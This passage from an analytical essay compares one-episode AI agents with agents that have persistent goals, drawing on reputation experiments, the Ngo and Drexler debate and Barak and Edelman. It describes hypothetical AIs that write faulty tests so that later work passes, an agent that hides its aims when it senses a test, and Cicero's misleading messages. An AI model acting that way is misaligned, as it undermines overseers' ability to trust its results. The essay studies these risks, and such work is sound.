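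A company that replaces its AI system every few months is in a similar position. Customers may trust the company's name without knowing or caring which system is behind it. The company can set the system's score directly, which is easier than relying on a market to give a retiring seller the right incentive. But if customers learn that the system is new, they may reasonably wonder whether it will behave like the old one.

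### What a good name sold for on eBay

*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) describes a controlled experiment that measured how much a seller's name was worth to buyers. John Swanson, a postcard dealer with a net rating above 2,000, prepared 200 matched pairs of lots for the experiment. He offered one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his usual name and the other under one of seven new names that he also ran. The packaging, shipping and service were the same, so buyers could be paying more only for the name and its record.

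The established name sold 63% of its lots and the new names sold 56%. The established name did better in 81 pairs, did worse in 58, and showed no measurable difference in the other 59. After allowing for unsold lots, the researchers estimated that buyers were willing to pay the established seller 8.1% more. The 95% interval runs from about −1% to 19%, so the premium was probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

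An owner could use a figure like this to estimate a continuation value. If a dealer sells 50 lots a week at $15 each, a premium of 8% is worth about $60 a week, or $3,100 a year. But the owner of a sales program also needs to know how much of that the program would lose by exaggerating the condition of one postcard, which is harder to measure. In a second experiment, the researchers gave three of the new sellers one or two complaints about items that were not as described, and compared them with new sellers who had none over 35 more pairs of lots. To their surprise, the complaints had no detectable effect on what buyers would pay.

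With so few pairs, the second experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. An owner who took the result to mean that complaints do no harm would set their cost at zero, and the program would then have no reason to describe its postcards honestly. The whole reputation could be worth thousands of dollars even though the data showed no loss from slight damage to it.

### Who works out the values?

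Ann could calculate her continuation values because she knew exactly how Bob would behave. A real owner usually has to estimate these values from experience, and a system that learns them from long-run results may end up pursuing long-run results itself.

Suppose Ann starts with a program that always defects, and she only keeps records. According to her records, a program in good standing with Bob went on to earn 14 points, with later rounds discounted as usual, and one in bad standing went on to earn 10. She enters these numbers as continuation values, lets the program choose again, and then updates her records.

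| Records come from | Value of good standing | Value of bad standing | Score for cooperating | Score for defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program that always defects | 14 | 10 | 15.6 | 14 |
| A program that cooperates while in good standing | 30 | 10 | 30 | 14 |

The program switches to cooperation after the first update, and the values are correct after the second. This procedure is called *policy iteration*. The records only predict earnings and the program only maximises one round's score, but the loop as a whole finds the policy with the best long-run total.

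The objection is partly right, because an owner who keeps updating the values from long-run results has built a system that optimises for the long run, even if the agent making each decision doesn't. But it still matters where the long-term optimisation happens. Ann can inspect the two numbers, change them or stop updating them, and a predictor that she scores only on accuracy gains nothing by steering the program. She would lose much of this control if she automated the whole loop and the values became millions of parameters that nobody could read.

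Some values are also much harder to learn than Ann's. M-FOS beat naive learners by steering how they learned over 100 episodes. To get the same result from a one-episode agent, the owner would have to know how much it is worth for an opponent to cooperate 80% of the time instead of 60%, given how the opponent will keep learning. The agent could then give up some reward to change the opponent's habits, but finding those values is most of the problem that M-FOS solved.

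Ngo (2019), an AI safety researcher, raises a related difficulty for Drexler in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*. He accepts that many individual services can be bounded, but he is much less sure about an overseer that assigns work to all the others. The overseer would need a broad understanding of the world and might need arbitrarily long episodes to carry out and monitor complex plans. Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too, in which case he says their real disagreement is about how competitive the divided version would be.

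### Slow owners and missed openings

Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that owners who confine AI systems to giving advice, and approve every decision themselves, will lose to competitors who don't. If a human accounts for half the time a trading system takes to make a decision, improving the rest of the system can at most double its speed. Humans can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people played with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, the programs did most of the playing, but people still added a lot by choosing among their suggestions. From around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong move.

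Ngo expects the same pressure to apply to chief executives. If a chief executive can't improve on the AI system's strategic advice, the company has no reason to keep them. It might then combine its AI systems into one and tell it to maximise shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. Drexler answers the objection about slowness by saying that a leader can choose quickly from a list of good options. This doesn't really answer Ngo, because it doesn't explain why a competitor would keep a leader whose choices added nothing.

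These are good arguments for letting AI systems act without asking, but a system can do that and still care about only one episode. Nobody approved Pluribus's bets during a hand. Ann can likewise set her program's continuation values in the morning and leave it alone all day. The owner's slowness matters only when the values need to change faster than the owner can change them.

An agent that cares about one episode can do worse for its owner than one with long-term aims when an opportunity comes up that the owner didn't foresee. Suppose a company scores its negotiating program on the profit from each contract plus the customer's satisfaction. During one negotiation, the program learns that a small customer is about to open a hundred shops. An agent that cared about the company's profits over the next ten years would offer this customer a very good deal. The one-episode program might not,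 because its score is calculated the same way for every small customer. The company could reward the program for reporting such discoveries, but a competitor may win the contract before anyone reads the report.

Curiosity raises a similar problem. Gwern argues that agents will learn more than advisers because they can choose what to investigate, provided their horizon is long enough for the exploration to be worthwhile. An owner could add the value of information to a one-episode agent's score, but that value is hard to estimate before you know what the information is.

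Here an agent with a persistent goal probably has an advantage, at least in businesses where surprises are common and valuable. It is unclear how large the advantage is, and the Pluribus and Cicero experiments don't help us estimate it, because neither program could have gained much for later episodes. The owner also has to weigh the good opportunities such an agent would find against those the owner wouldn't want it to take, like Drexler's power grid.

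### Work that is hard to divide

Ngo's other main objection is that many tasks are hard to divide into separate parts. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he kept revising it. He doesn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. He also notes that systems that learn their own internal structure already tend to outperform systems whose structure humans designed, and that building separate services that all need the same abilities may be wasteful.

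Cicero offers some support for this. Humans had to specify how its planning system and language model would communicate, and the list of orders they used could not express conditional promises, which matter in negotiation. This omission may explain some of Cicero's misleading messages.

But a unified system can still be a one-episode agent. Pluribus planned its bluffs together with its bets on strong hands, yet it optimised only for the current hand. A language model could similarly research, plan and write a whole report as one task, without any goal for the next one. Ngo's objection therefore counts against Drexler's division of labour more than against one-episode agents.

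It does push towards longer and broader episodes, though. If a company's marketing, pricing and product design depend on one another, it may get better results by scoring one system on the whole year than by scoring three systems on each week. A company that kept extending the episode to ten or twenty years would eventually have an agent whose time limit made little practical difference. The company would have better integrated decisions, but it would lose most of the reassurance that a short episode provides. It would also face the problem Barak and Edelman describe, that rewards at the end of very long tasks are hard to learn from.

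### Does training on single episodes produce one-episode agents?

Pluribus's calculations cover only the current hand because Brown and Sandholm wrote them that way. Developers of general-purpose language models have less control over their models' goals. They choose what to reward in training, but the model may learn any of several goals that lead to the same rewards.

Barak and Edelman think that short-term training will usually produce short-term behaviour. They imagine developers training an AI to write code that passes a set of tests. Later, the AI also writes the tests for its own future work. It could write one faulty test, accept a low score on that task and then pass every later task easily. Barak and Edelman argue that it won't, because training rewarded each task separately rather than its total score.

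They give a similar example from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word of human-written text. If GPT-3 were maximising its total score over a long passage of its own, it could write "blah" again and again. The first few would be hard to predict and score badly, but the later ones would be easy. GPT-3 doesn't do this. The example shows that a model doesn't automatically start maximising its total score, but it is a weak test because GPT-3 never wrote the text it had to predict during that training, so it had no chance to learn that the trick would work.

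Training on separate episodes may also fail to distinguish a one-episode agent from one with a persistent goal. Suppose one AI programmer cares only about passing today's tests, and another wants people to keep using it for years. During training, the second passes today's tests too, because good work is the best way to stay in use. If nothing it does in one task can affect the next, both get identical scores, so the scores don't favour either. The difference appears only when they start writing their own future tests. Drexler's point about wasted effort suggests that training would slightly favour the first programmer, since the second spends some of its thinking on the future. But this effect may be very weak in a large model that has computation to spare.

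In a footnote, Barak and Edelman accept that training in short episodes could accidentally produce long-term goals, but they expect avoiding this to be easier than giving a long-term agent exactly the right goals. They also argue that a long-term goal will appear consistently only if it helps with the training objective or is correlated with it. This argument is a reasonable reply to the claim that every powerful system will develop such goals, but it is less reassuring to an owner who has to trust one particular system.

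Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote a 2023 report on AI deception, calls the second programmer's aim a "beyond-episode goal". He defines an episode as the period over which training pushes the system to do well, which may be longer than the period its developers had in mind. For example, developers might score a system on each conversation separately but keep only the versions that people are still using a month later. This selection rewards behavior that brings people back, even though the scores for individual conversations don't reward it.

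In 2020, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike built a simple test for hidden incentives of this kind. An agent plays a sort of prisoner's dilemma with its later self, in which cooperating lowers its reward now but raises it by more at the next step. An agent that cares only about the immediate reward should defect. But when the researchers added an outer process that regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best, some agents learned to cooperate. The researchers could reduce the effect by moving agents between environments, so that an agent that cooperated was no longer there to receive the later reward.

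An owner could run a similar test on a finished system by offering it an easier task tomorrow in return for a small loss today. If it accepts, it isn't a one-episode agent. If it refuses, the owner learns less, because an agent that wanted to stay in use might also refuse if it realised it was being tested.
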